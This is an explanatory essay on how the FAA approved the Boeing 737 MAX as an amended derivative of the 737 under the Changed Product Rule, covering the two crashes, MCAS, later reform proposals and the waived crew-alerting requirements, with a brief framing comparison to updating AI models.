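# The Boeing 737 MAX: approval as a derivative aircraft, and what it suggests for updated AI models

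## The aircraft, the two crashes and how airliner designs are approved

The Boeing 737 MAX is a family of single-aisle passenger jets, the fourth generation of an airliner that entered service in 1968. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the first model of the family, the MAX 8, on 8 March 2017. It did so by amending the approval it first issued for the 737 in December 1967, so in regulatory terms the MAX was a changed version of a fifty-year-old aircraft. One MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

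Much of the argument since then has been about how much of an approved product someone must re-examine when the manufacturer changes it. AI developers face a similar question whenever they update a model they have already tested. Aviation regulators have had decades to work out an answer, and they have settled terms for it.

### Approving a design and clearing an aircraft

An airliner in the United States needs several separate approvals before it carries passengers. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel that the US Transportation Secretary set up after the crashes to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, sorts them by what each one covers. A type certificate covers a design and means that it meets the FAA's safety rules. A production certificate covers a manufacturer and means that its factories and quality checks can turn out copies of that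 design. An airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft and means that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. Airlines and pilots also need their own approvals.

One type certificate can therefore cover thousands of aircraft. If the regulator misses a safety flaw in the design, every aircraft built to that design will have the flaw, whereas a badly fitted part affects only one. Each of these aircraft will still pass its individual inspection, because the inspector checks that it matches the design.

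To get a type certificate, a manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed design and then applies. The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet and the version of each. The version matters because the FAA keeps amending its rules, so a design that meets one version of a rule may fail a later one. If a feature is too novel for existing rules to cover, the FAA writes a "special condition", in effect a rule for that one design.

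The manufacturer then submits plans for showing compliance by analysis, laboratory test or flight test. Inspectors check that the parts on test match the drawings, and the FAA flies the aircraft itself before a final board meets to issue the certificate. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft complies, and the FAA must decide whether it does, though the FAA may delegate some of those decisions to the manufacturer's own employees. The process usually takes five to eight years, according to the Special Committee, and took five for the MAX.

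A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft design can apply for an amended type certificate, which adds the changed design to the existing certificate, unless the change is so extensive that the FAA requires a new certificate. For an amended certificate, the FAA examines only the changes and whatever they affect. A model approved this way is called a derivative.

The certification basis of a derivative aircraft can contain rules of very different ages. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, recorded such a mix for the MAX in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Some rules applied in their 1967 versions, some in the versions current when Boeing applied to certify the MAX, and others in versions from the years between. Boeing also chose to meet a few rules newer than its application.

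By 2017 the 737 had been through the amendment process many times, as the approval dates that the Special Committee compiled show.

| Generation | Models | FAA approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 737-100, -200, -200C | 1967–1968 |
| Classic | 737-300, -400, -500 | 1984–1990 |
| Next Generation (NG) | 737-600, -700, -700C, -800, -900, -900ER | 1997–2007 |
| MAX (to early 2018) | MAX 8, MAX 9 | 2017–2018 |

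The MAX 8 was the thirteenth 737 model, and so the twelfth derivative of the 737-100. (Some sources count thirteen amendments because they include the MAX 9.) The committee noted that the equivalent Airbus certificate, for the A319, A320 and A321, had been amended 43 times. This is good evidence that amending an existing certificate was an ordinary route to approval, but weaker evidence about the MAX in particular, because the number of amendments doesn't show how large each change was.

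### New engines instead of a new aircraft

Boeing had been considering replacing the 737 with an entirely new aircraft, rather than another derivative, since 2005. In December 2010 its European competitor Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing single-aisle jet with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to do the same. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

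The plan lasted about half a year. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs what happened, partly from press accounts. American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive called his counterpart at Boeing to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. The order, made public on 20 July, was for 260 aircraft of the A320 family, 130 of them the new version. American also promised to buy 200 aircraft from Boeing, including 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched it on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

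Cost and time both favored putting new engines on the 737 over designing a new aircraft. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the aviation consultancy Teal Group, estimated in 2011 that developing a 737 with new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for a new aircraft. These are an outsider's round numbers, but even a large error in them would leave a wide gap. Boeing was also reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787, its newest long-haul jet. According to the House committee staff, Boeing executives feared that airlines would buy from Airbus rather than wait for a new design.

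Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the 737 MAX on 27 January 2012. The FAA settled the certification basis in February 2014, and Boeing began flight tests in January 2016. The FAA finished its flight tests in February 2017 and approved the aircraft a month later. By then Boeing had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers, and the MAX later became the fastest-selling aircraft in the company's history. Malindo Air, a Malaysian carrier, flew the first paying passengers in May 2017.

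The 737 sits low to the ground with its engines under the wings, and the MAX's new engines were too large to hang where the old ones had. To gain clearance, Boeing lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches and mounted the engines higher and further forward, which changed the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The FAA (2020), in the summary of its review of the aircraft, described the result as a problem of feel. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air too steeply to keep it flying. As a pilot pulls the nose up towards a stall, the rules require the control column to resist with a certain force. In the MAX, the column became lighter than the rules allow, both near a stall and in some turns that load the aircraft heavily. The House committee staff said more strongly that the aircraft had become more likely to pitch up, and so to risk a stall. The FAA stressed that airliners do not normally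 fly in these conditions. An aircraft must still meet the rules for them to be certified.

Boeing dealt with this in software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a pilot's command. That restored the required feel and helped the MAX handle like the NG models that pilots already knew. According to the FAA, the MAX would not have met the regulations without MCAS.

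### The crashes and the grounding

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died in the recovery work. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi and crashed after six minutes, killing 157.

A false sensor reading triggered both accidents. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS took its reading from only one of them. On both flights that sensor wrongly showed the nose to be far too high, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a US Congressional Research Service report by Bart Elias (2021). MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the crews tried to bring it up.

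The MAX kept flying between the crashes. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for crews facing this kind of unexpected nose-down movement. Boeing began work on a software change, but it was not ready when the second aircraft crashed. China and the European Union grounded the MAX immediately. The FAA waited until 13 March 2019, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two accidents had a common cause.

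The FAA dealt with the MAX's design and the individual aircraft separately when it returned the MAX to service. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency approved Boeing's revised design on 17 November 2020. The next day it lifted the grounding order and issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding instruction to correct an unsafe condition, for the aircraft that already held airworthiness certificates. Before these aircraft could carry passengers, airlines had to make the changes to each one and put their pilots through new training. Boeing had also built more MAXs during the grounding, and the FAA decided to inspect each of them in person before issuing airworthiness certificates for them.

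The Brazilian airline Gol flew the first passengers after the grounding on 9 December 2020. Canada and the European Union cleared the aircraft in January 2021. According to Elias, China was reportedly still negotiating with Boeing in July 2021 over the conditions for its own checks.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act tightened the FAA's supervision of certification work by manufacturers' staff, required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks, and required the FAA to revise its guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems. It also repealed two provisions of a 2018 act that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating more of it.

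### Who investigated

Three accident investigation bodies examined the crashes. Indonesia's national transport safety committee, the Komite Nasional Keselamatan Transportasi (KNKT), investigated the Lion Air crash and published its final report in October 2019. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau investigated the second crash and had issued only preliminary and interim reports by the time the MAX returned to service. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's accident investigator, took part in both investigations and published its own recommendations in September 2019.

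Other inquiries examined how the aircraft had been approved, and their remits differed a good deal. The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) in the spring of 2019 under Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, the US space agency NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the FAA chose staff who had not helped certify the MAX. The team spent two weeks going through Boeing's compliance documents. Its remit covered only the flight control system, and its recommendations are those of individual members, who did not have to agree on them.

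The Special Committee reviewed the certification system as a whole and reported in January 2020. Its five members were led by Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general, and Lee Moak, a former head of the main US pilots' union. They worked mainly through briefings and interviews with the FAA, Boeing and others in the industry. They described their task as to gather and analyse information and "not find fault", which matters when weighing their broadly favourable view of the system as evidence.

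The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the department, including the FAA, produced a factual chronology in June 2020 that deliberately made no recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). Its second report, in February 2021, examined weaknesses in how the FAA had certified the MAX and delegated the work, and made recommendations.

The Democratic majority staff of the House committee examined the documents in the most depth. Over 18 months they collected an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and conducted about two dozen interviews, including some with the Boeing managers who had run the MAX programme. Their September 2020 report is the work of one party's staff and reads in places like a prosecution. It is also the source of many of the internal Boeing emails and presentations that later accounts rely on,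 and readers can judge those separately from the staff's commentary.

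## When a changed aircraft counts as a new one

Manufacturers often change approved designs, and most changes are too small to make the result a new aircraft. The FAA assesses changes under two federal regulations, 14 CFR 21.19 and 21.101, which together make up the Changed Product Rule. Section 21.19 governs whether the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. If it does not, section 21.101 governs which parts of the aircraft must meet current rules and which may meet older ones.

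The FAA decides separately whether a changed aircraft falls under current rules and whether it needs a new certificate. It judged the MAX different enough from its predecessor to fall under current rules, but not to need a new certificate.

### Substantial, significant and not significant

Under section 21.19, a changed aircraft needs a new type certificate if the FAA finds the change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation of compliance" with the rules. Such a change is called substantial. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), a guidance circular, explains this vague phrase for manufacturers. A manufacturer normally reuses much of the evidence behind an earlier approval by arguing that the new aircraft is similar to the old one. The change is substantial if most of that evidence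 no longer applies because the methods and models behind it do not hold for the new design.

A significant change is a lesser one. The manufacturer may keep the existing certificate, but the change must meet current rules unless an exception applies. Under section 21.101, as it stands in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations), either of two conditions makes a change significant automatically:

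- The aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction.
- The assumptions behind the certification of the original aircraft no longer hold.

The general configuration is roughly the aircraft's layout, and the principles of construction are its materials and building methods. The assumptions are harder to define. The FAA's examples of changes that would invalidate them include pressurizing an unpressurized fuselage, converting a land aircraft to operate from water, and expanding the approved limits on the conditions in which an aircraft may fly. The agency's list of the characteristics behind these assumptions is broad enough to cover pilot training.

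The FAA judges whether a change is significant by its effect on the aircraft as a whole, which it calls the product level. Replacing one component usually isn't significant. A change to a single system can be significant if it alters the whole aircraft, as when a manufacturer replaces mechanical flight controls with electronic ones.

Any other change is not significant and may meet older rules if the FAA considers those rules adequate. Changes the FAA classes as "minor" automatically count as not significant.

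| Class of change | Test | Type certificate | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Needs a substantially complete investigation of compliance | New | Current rules for the whole aircraft |
| Significant | Alters the general configuration, principles of construction or certification assumptions | Existing | Current rules for the change and the areas it affects, unless an exception applies |
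| Not significant | Anything less | Existing | Older rules allowed if adequate |

### The order of the decisions

The FAA issued its current circular in 2016, after the decision on the MAX, to replace a 2010 edition. But the main questions come from the rule itself, and the FAA considers them in a fixed order.

The manufacturer starts by naming the exact model it is changing, known as the baseline product, and listing every change. It must also count earlier changes of the same kind made since it last brought that area of the aircraft under newer rules. If it wants to raise an aircraft's weight by 5 per cent, and has already made increases of 4 and 3 per cent since then, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 per cent.

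The FAA then decides whether the change is substantial. One very large change can qualify, and so can the combined effect of a series of smaller ones.

If the change is not substantial, the next question is whether it is significant. (A manufacturer that volunteers to meet current rules can skip this question.) The manufacturer sorts its changes into groups that depend on one another. To carry more passengers, for example, it may lengthen the fuselage, which adds weight and so requires more thrust. Those changes form one group. If the manufacturer also modernizes the flight deck, that change is separate because it has its own purpose. The manufacturer proposes a classification for each group, and the FAA makes the final decision.

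The next step is to identify the affected area. This includes any part of the aircraft that needs a new finding that it complies with the rules, even if the part itself hasn't changed. The FAA gives the example of a manufacturer that adds a fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit. The old tanks stay the same, but fuel now moves between tanks differently and the gauges must measure it differently, so the whole fuel system may be affected. General characteristics such as handling or ease of evacuation can be affected too. If the manufacturer believes an area is unaffected, it must justify that to the FAA.

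If the manufacturer and the FAA both overlook an effect at this step, nobody checks whether the affected area still complies, and the old approval stands.

A significant change and the areas it affects must by default meet the version of each rule in force on the date of application. The manufacturer may use an older version if it persuades the FAA that the current one would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical, but the older version cannot predate the one that already applied to the baseline product. Finally, the FAA checks that the resulting list of rules is adequate for the aircraft.

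### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Before the early 1940s, a US manufacturer that fitted a different engine to an approved aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the rules in force at the time. This was not a great burden while the rules changed slowly. When they began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor started requiring a new certificate only for quite extensive changes. For smaller changes, the manufacturer could generally choose between the rules in its existing certificate and the current ones. The FAA could require newer rules if the old ones did not adequately cover a novel feature, but it could not require them simply to make aircraft safer.

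By the 1990s, manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and keeping old ones in production for decades, the FAA wrote in the Federal Register (2000) when it issued the Changed Product Rule. Each new model differed little from the one before, but over time the changes could add up to an aircraft that was considerably different from the original and had never had to meet all the recent rules. Some aircraft then in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. The FAA said that in practice these aircraft had features that addressed the intent of most current standards, and it did not call them unsafe.

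The new rule required the manufacturer to meet current rules for a change unless it could show that an exception applied. Previously, the FAA had to show that the old rules were inadequate. The FAA wanted an aircraft that had become essentially new through a series of changes to be about as safe as a comparable new design. It published the rule on 7 June 2000 and made it mandatory for airliners from 10 December 2001.

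The rule responded to safety concerns and to growing international concern that manufacturers of changed aircraft had an unfair advantage over those that designed new ones and had to meet every current requirement. Fairchild Dornier, an aircraft manufacturer, argued that this advantage was the real problem the FAA was trying to solve. The FAA replied that complaints about competition had helped start the work, but that the justification for the rule was safety.

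One commenter predicted that the rule would make certification so expensive that manufacturers would stop improving existing designs. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority worried instead that the FAA seemed to be moving towards allowing larger changes without a new certificate.

The FAA also explained why it did not require every changed aircraft to meet every current rule. Doing so would be expensive, and redesigning a part that has worked well for years can introduce unforeseen problems. In the agency's view, it mattered whether the aircraft was as safe as practicable, not what kind of certificate it had.

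This is a good argument for leaving alone the parts that a change does not affect. It is much weaker for a new part, or for an old part that must now work in different conditions, because the service record covers neither. The approach therefore relies on the manufacturer and the FAA correctly identifying the affected areas.

### From "changed product" to "change"

The FAA originally wrote section 21.101 to require the manufacturer to show that the "changed product" met the rules. The regulations define a product as a whole aircraft, engine or propeller, so the rule, read literally, required a manufacturer to show that the entire aircraft complied for every sizeable change.

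Nobody applied the rule that way. In December 2012 the FAA replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change", effective 4 February 2013. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), which answers the two comments the agency received, describes the new wording as a clarification of existing practice. In its example, a manufacturer that changes the fitting that holds a passenger seat must show again that the seat's structure meets the crash rules, but need not test the fabric again for fire.

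Boeing commented on a possible increase in paperwork. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, had a more serious concern that the new wording would let manufacturers assess a change at the level of a single system or component, and assess several changes one by one, without anyone considering their total effect on the aircraft.

The FAA answered that Transport Canada had confused two issues. The amendment limited what the manufacturer had to show but did not alter how the FAA decided whether a change was significant. The agency said it would still make that decision for the whole aircraft and in the context of earlier changes. The FAA left the wording unchanged.

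The FAA was right that the amendment did not change its policy on significance. But that policy was in its guidance, and the regulation did not contain the words "product level". Ten years later, a group of regulators that included the FAA recommended adding them, so the text was evidently not clear enough on this point.

The amendment took effect halfway through the work on the MAX's certification basis. The FAA classified the aircraft in July 2012 under the old wording and settled the list of applicable rules in February 2014 under the new wording. If the FAA's account of its own practice is accurate, the amendment made no practical difference to the MAX.

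### How the FAA classified the MAX

On 30 June 2012, five months after applying for an amended certificate, Boeing sent the FAA a G-1 issue paper. Manufacturers and the FAA use these papers to work out a certification basis and record how they settle disagreements about it. Boeing listed 201 differences between the MAX 8 and the 737-800, the NG model used as the starting point. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure broke them down as follows.

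| Type of change | Number |
|---|---|
| Systems (including 15 to avionics and 13 to flight controls) | 94 |
| Airframe | 56 |
| Propulsion | 36 |
| Payload | 15 |
| Total | 201 |

Besides having different engines, the MAX was more than 6,500 pounds heavier than the NG and had a modernized flight deck and a tail cone 43 inches longer. Boeing mentioned MCAS only briefly, as one of several software changes to the flight control system.

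The House committee staff call all 201 items "significant changes". The number shows how widely the MAX differed from its predecessor, but it does not measure significance in the legal sense. A single change to the flight controls could be significant on its own, while a long list of trivial changes might not be.

On 21 July 2012, the FAA found that the MAX 8 was "a significant product level change", the strictest finding it could make without requiring a new type certificate. Boeing had to meet the rules in effect on the date of application for everything it had changed or affected, or justify each exception it wanted.

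The FAA therefore did not approve the MAX as a minor change, though people often say it did. The agency contributed to the confusion. House committee staff found a page on the FAA's website, last modified in December 2019, that described the MAX as having "minor changes" from the NG and gave this as the reason for the amended certificate. Both statements contradict the 2012 finding. "Minor" is the lowest class in the FAA's scheme, and the agency amended the certificate because it had not found the change to be substantial.

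The staff saw the page as an attempt to play down the differences between the two aircraft. It may only have been a careless summary for the public, but the FAA published it after both crashes, when the MAX's classification was already publicly disputed.

It is harder to say whether the FAA should have found the change substantial. The agency's examples of substantial changes are drastic ones, such as moving from a high wing to a low one, replacing a metal airframe with a composite one, and changing the number or location of the engines. These examples appear in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by a mostly industry committee that reviewed the rule. Boeing moved the MAX's two engines forward and up but kept both under the wings. By these examples, the changes to the MAX were far from substantial.

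The committee also found that manufacturers making changes this large usually apply for a new certificate voluntarily, without analysing whether section 21.19 requires it. In other cases, some had failed to consider section 21.19 at all because the guidance lacked detail. This suggests that the section rarely forces a new certificate on a manufacturer that doesn't want one.

Boeing compared the MAX with the 737-800, so all 201 changes are differences from a model that was itself the product of three decades of changes to the 1967 design. Under the FAA's current guidance, a series of changes can be substantial in combination, but a manufacturer that lists only the differences from its previous model gives the FAA little help in judging the whole series.

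### Attempts at reform

Congress took up these questions in section 117 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020 after the crashes. It told the FAA to improve the process for amended certificates and to make sure proposed changes are evaluated from the perspective of the whole aircraft. The FAA also had to consider whether to set a time limit after which a type certificate could not be amended, and whether to rule out amended certificates for certain design changes, such as a new or revised flight control system.

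The act required the FAA to work with other countries, and the agency formed a group with the regulators of the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), the group rejected a time limit, in line with a study the FAA had commissioned from MITRE, a research organization. MITRE concluded that the agency could get a similar result at lower cost by identifying the rules most critical to safety and leaving manufacturers less room to negotiate over them. The group also recommended that each regulator set up an advisory board to make its classifications more consistent.

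The FAA group's most important proposal was the reference type design, a fixed starting point for deciding whether a change is substantial. Without one, a manufacturer can compare each model with the one just before it, so small changes can add up without ever requiring a new certificate. The reference would be the design the regulator first certified. A manufacturer could move it to a later model only by showing that the entire model met every rule in effect on the date of application, with no exceptions.

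For the 737 family, this would probably have meant comparing the MAX with the 737-100 of 1967. The MAX could be certified under the 1967 versions of some rules only because the 737-800 had been too, so the 737-800 would have been unlikely to qualify as a later reference. The proposal would have required the FAA to consider fifty years of changes together, though it would not by itself have made the MAX a substantial change.

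The FAA set up its rulemaking committee in April 2024 to turn these ideas into workable rules. Foreign regulators attended only as observers, and the industry members did most of the drafting. The industry members work for the companies that the rule binds, so their interests matter in weighing the result.

In December 2024 the committee made 14 recommendations. It opposed any test for a substantial change that relied on a single number, such as an increase in weight or thrust, and preferred to consider several criteria together. It pointed out that weight and thrust had gone up by about 30 per cent in the Airbus single-aisle family with no change to the airframe or systems except a longer fuselage.

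The FAA committee thought that a change to an aircraft's systems, even a switch to electronic flight controls, would not be substantial on its own, because most of the evidence about the rest of the aircraft would still be valid. By that reasoning, adding MCAS could not have required a new type certificate.

The committee was "generally not in favor" of a reference type design that differed from the baseline product, but it drafted provisions in case the FAA adopted one. It wanted manufacturers to be able to justify keeping an existing certificate for some changes that passed the threshold for a substantial change. It also asked for relief for aircraft already approved or in development.

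In July 2025 the FAA asked the committee to define its terms more clearly and to do more work on affected areas and exceptions. In comments sent in August and October, the international group of regulators objected that the committee's definition of a "product level change" was complex and imprecise, and that it might lead the FAA to find fewer changes significant. The group also considered the new definition of the assumptions behind a certification ambiguous and possibly too restrictive.

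The committee replied in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report*, dated 8 July 2026. It shortened the definition of a product level change but conceded less on the assumptions. It believed that regulators had been using the existing definition as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant. Under the new definition, a change would invalidate the assumptions only if it created or altered hazards so much that the manufacturer could not reuse its original way of showing compliance. The committee also left pilot training out of the new definition.

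Two other proposals in the addendum would narrow the rule. A change now counts as substantial if "most" of the existing evidence no longer applies, and the committee would raise this to "nearly all". The FAA must also consider how much the regulations have changed when it decides whether a design change is significant, and the committee would remove that requirement.

The committee took the opposite approach to affected areas. Its new definition expressly includes pilot workload and human factors, meaning how people interact with the aircraft. It also asked the FAA to publish a standard method for finding affected areas, which the manufacturer would repeat as the design develops. The manufacturer would have to widen its first estimate of the affected area to account for rules that cover every system on the aircraft, such as the general rule on system safety. A manufacturer following this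 method would have less excuse for treating a new function as a local software change.

The reference type design remained as a compromise. The regulators insisted that a reference aircraft meet one consistent set of rules throughout. The FAA committee accepted this and asked in return that those rules stay fixed if the programme ran late. In the committee's example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 for approval of an aircraft with a new, heavier engine and a larger fan. Delays force it to reset its application date to February 2025, and newer rules then apply to the changes it is making. But the aircraft as a whole would need to meet only the February 2023 rules to qualify as a reference.

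The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) set the committee's mandate to end on 15 July 2026, which leaves the next step to the FAA. The agency had aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The law also requires it to publish a final rule within three years, according to a US paper on the Environmental Protection Agency's website, EPA (2024), which cites a "Section 344".

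The FAA does not appear to have proposed a new rule yet on when a changed aircraft needs a new certificate. In June 2026 it proposed modernizing some of its standards for airliners, but the Department of Transportation's summary covers only the standards themselves. On 17 August 2026, section 21.101 in the eCFR still had the same two automatic triggers for a significant change.

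## Exceptions from current rules and the missing crew-alerting system

Because the MAX was classed as a significant change, it had to meet current rules, but Boeing asked the FAA for several exceptions. The most disputed one concerns 14 CFR 25.1322, the rule on how a cockpit alerts its crew to failures. The FAA waived parts of that rule for the MAX in 2014.

This decision was an exception under the Changed Product Rule, a procedure that involves only the manufacturer and the FAA. News reports often call it an exemption, but a manufacturer has to request an exemption publicly, through a notice in the Federal Register on which anyone may comment. The details of the exception became public in October 2019, seven months after the second crash, when The Seattle Times published *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*. Its reporters had read the relevant parts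 of Boeing's submission.

### When a part may meet an older rule

The FAA can grant an exception for an affected part if meeting the current rule would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical.

Complying with a current rule does not contribute materially to safety if the existing design, or experience with it, already shows a comparable level of safety. The FAA gives the example of a manufacturer that lengthens a fuselage slightly and fits the new section with the same seats and overhead bins as the rest of the cabin. A long, safe service record can also be enough. But the FAA will not accept the record if the agency wrote the newer rule to correct a deficiency in that design, or if the record is not relevant to the hazard the rule addresses.

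Compliance with a current rule is impractical if it would cost too much for the safety it adds. This question comes up only when the rule would contribute materially to safety. A manufacturer claiming impracticality may not cite its own size or finances, or count the cost of redoing drawings and compliance documents.

The FAA's guidance sets out a method for both grounds, which other methods may replace:

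1. Identify the rule, the older version and the current one.
2. Identify the hazard that the rule addresses.
3. List what the hazard can lead to, from injuries to the loss of an aircraft.
4. Estimate how often each outcome has happened and how often it will happen in future.
5. Judge how well full compliance would deal with the hazard, on a five-level scale from "fully effective in all cases" to a partial remedy with harmful side effects.
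6. Estimate the extra cost of complying, and the costs that complying would avoid.
7. Record the conclusion.

Extra costs can include labor, materials, lost revenue and training, while avoided costs include the costs of accidents, lawsuits and investigations. The manufacturer analyzes these costs, and the FAA decides whether to accept the analysis. The FAA sets no threshold. It acknowledges that clear criteria are hard to specify and that judgements of effectiveness are usually subjective.

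Two of the FAA's examples show how much an exception depends on the particular design. In one, a manufacturer wants to keep its old fuel tank covers, which flying debris might pierce. Large jets had suffered two such accidents in 200 million departures. Stronger covers would cost little, so the manufacturer must fit them. In the other, a company converting a passenger aircraft to carry freight wants relief from a rule on sudden loss of cabin pressure, a hazard with four accidents in the same number of departures. The FAA grants this exception despite the worse accident record, because the company has already strengthened the aircraft to withstand a hole two to three times as large as the original design could, and full compliance would require major changes to the floor beams.

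A small calculation shows how the answer depends on the benefit assumed. The fleet from the fuel tank example, 2,000 aircraft making five flights a day, would make 73 million flights in 20 years. The calculation uses two invented figures, a total cost of $1 billion per accident and a cost of $400 million to comply with the newer rule. The benefit of complying is the number of flights multiplied by the accident rate, the share of accidents that compliance prevents and the cost of an accident.

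| Accident rate assumed | Share prevented | Accidents avoided | Benefit | Worth $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million flights (the historical rate) | All | 0.73 | $730 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 million flights | A quarter | 0.18 | $183 million | No |
| 1 in 20 million flights | A quarter | 0.91 | $913 million | Yes |

The cost is the same in every row. The result changes with a judgement about effectiveness, and changes back if the new model is five times as prone to the hazard as its predecessors. A manufacturer that takes its accident rate from the old fleet assumes that its changes do not affect that rate.

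### What the rule requires and what the MAX had

The alerting rule draws on past accidents in which crews missed or misread warnings. An urgent alert must reach the pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The system must not produce inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, and pilots must be able to suppress a false alert that distracts them.

Boeing meets these requirements with the Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), which it introduced on the 757 and 767 in the early 1980s. When something fails, EICAS shows a message on a central screen, colored by urgency, and typically shows the steps for the pilots to take. Boeing has put it on every new type since. Boeing considered EICAS for the 737 at least twice before the MAX and decided against it.

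The MAX kept the 737's older arrangement, in which a warning light comes on at the top of the instrument panel and the pilots work out the cause from clusters of switches, dials and lights, many of them overhead. In a 2019 internal ethics complaint, the Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank wrote that Mike Carriker, Boeing's chief pilot for product development, had proposed studying EICAS for the MAX, and that Boeing dropped the idea because of its overall cost. Carriker told The Seattle Times only that the installation would be challenging and that the 737 did not have enough sensors.

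### How Boeing made its case

On 14 June 2012, about two weeks before Boeing sent the FAA its list of changes, a Boeing employee gave a presentation on the risk that the alerting rule posed to the programme. According to the slides, which staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, many of the MAX's alerts were new or revised, so the current rule applied to them, and the 737's method of alerting would not comply. A compliant design would resemble the 787's cockpit, threaten the programme's cost and schedule, and have a "significant" effect on pilot training for airlines that already flew 737s.

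The employee proposed arguing that compliance was impractical, and noted that this depended on persuading the FAA that the safety improvement was "not overwhelming". The programme would need help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story", and support from Boeing's authorized representatives, the employees who could make findings on the FAA's behalf.

The rule allows manufacturers to argue for exceptions, so preparing an argument was not improper. But the slides show that Boeing chose its conclusion before working out the cost, and that it planned to win over the people who were supposed to judge such proposals for the FAA.

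Boeing's submission began with the 737's record. By 2011 the family had made 213 million departures, 42 million of them in the NG models. Boeing then had to deal with three fatal crashes between 2002 and 2011 in which the alerting system had played a part:

- In 2005 a Helios Airways crew in Greece mistook a warning of lost cabin pressure for a different alert with an identical sound. All 121 people on board died.
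- In 2008 an Aeroflot-Nord captain in Russia heard a warning that his aircraft was banking too steeply and turned the wrong way. All 88 people on board died.
- In 2009 a Turkish Airlines crew approaching Amsterdam noticed too late a visual warning that their speed was too low. Nine people died.

After each crash, Boeing had designed a remedy. These were a light to distinguish the two alerts, a voice telling the pilot which way to roll, and a spoken warning of low speed. Boeing argued that these remedies had fixed the problems and that there was no reason to expect the MAX's accident rate to differ much from the NG's. The FAA had not required airlines to install the two voice alerts on older 737s, so some of those planes may not have had them.

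Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars, including redesigning the aircraft's systems and revising the training and documentation used by 75,000 pilots and many mechanics. Airlines would have paid much of the training cost, which would have made the MAX harder to sell.

On 6 February 2014 the FAA noted that it and Boeing might disagree about the reasons for some of the proposed exceptions. It recorded that one of Boeing's main reasons was to keep the flight deck common with other 737s, and that Boeing expected a system like EICAS to have a major effect on the training pilots would need to move to the MAX. In April 2014 the FAA agreed that the safety benefit of full compliance did not justify the cost, and removed four clauses of the alerting rule from the MAX's requirements.

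Much of the argument depended on the cost estimate. At the invented price of $1 billion per accident, a $10 billion system would have to prevent more than ten crashes, so hardly any plausible assumption about its benefits would have made it worthwhile. But the estimate is hard to believe. It equals what the analyst Richard Aboulafia thought a new aircraft would cost, and is more than three times his figure for developing the MAX. Even if Boeing had needed another $3 billion for design, the remaining $7 billion would come to more than $90,000 for each of the 75,000 pilots, though some of it would have gone to mechanics and manuals.

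Analysts at MITRE, the research organization that studied amended certificates for the FAA, concluded in March 2022 that the FAA could not have evaluated the figure effectively, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022). They called the decision to grant the exception "inherently flawed".

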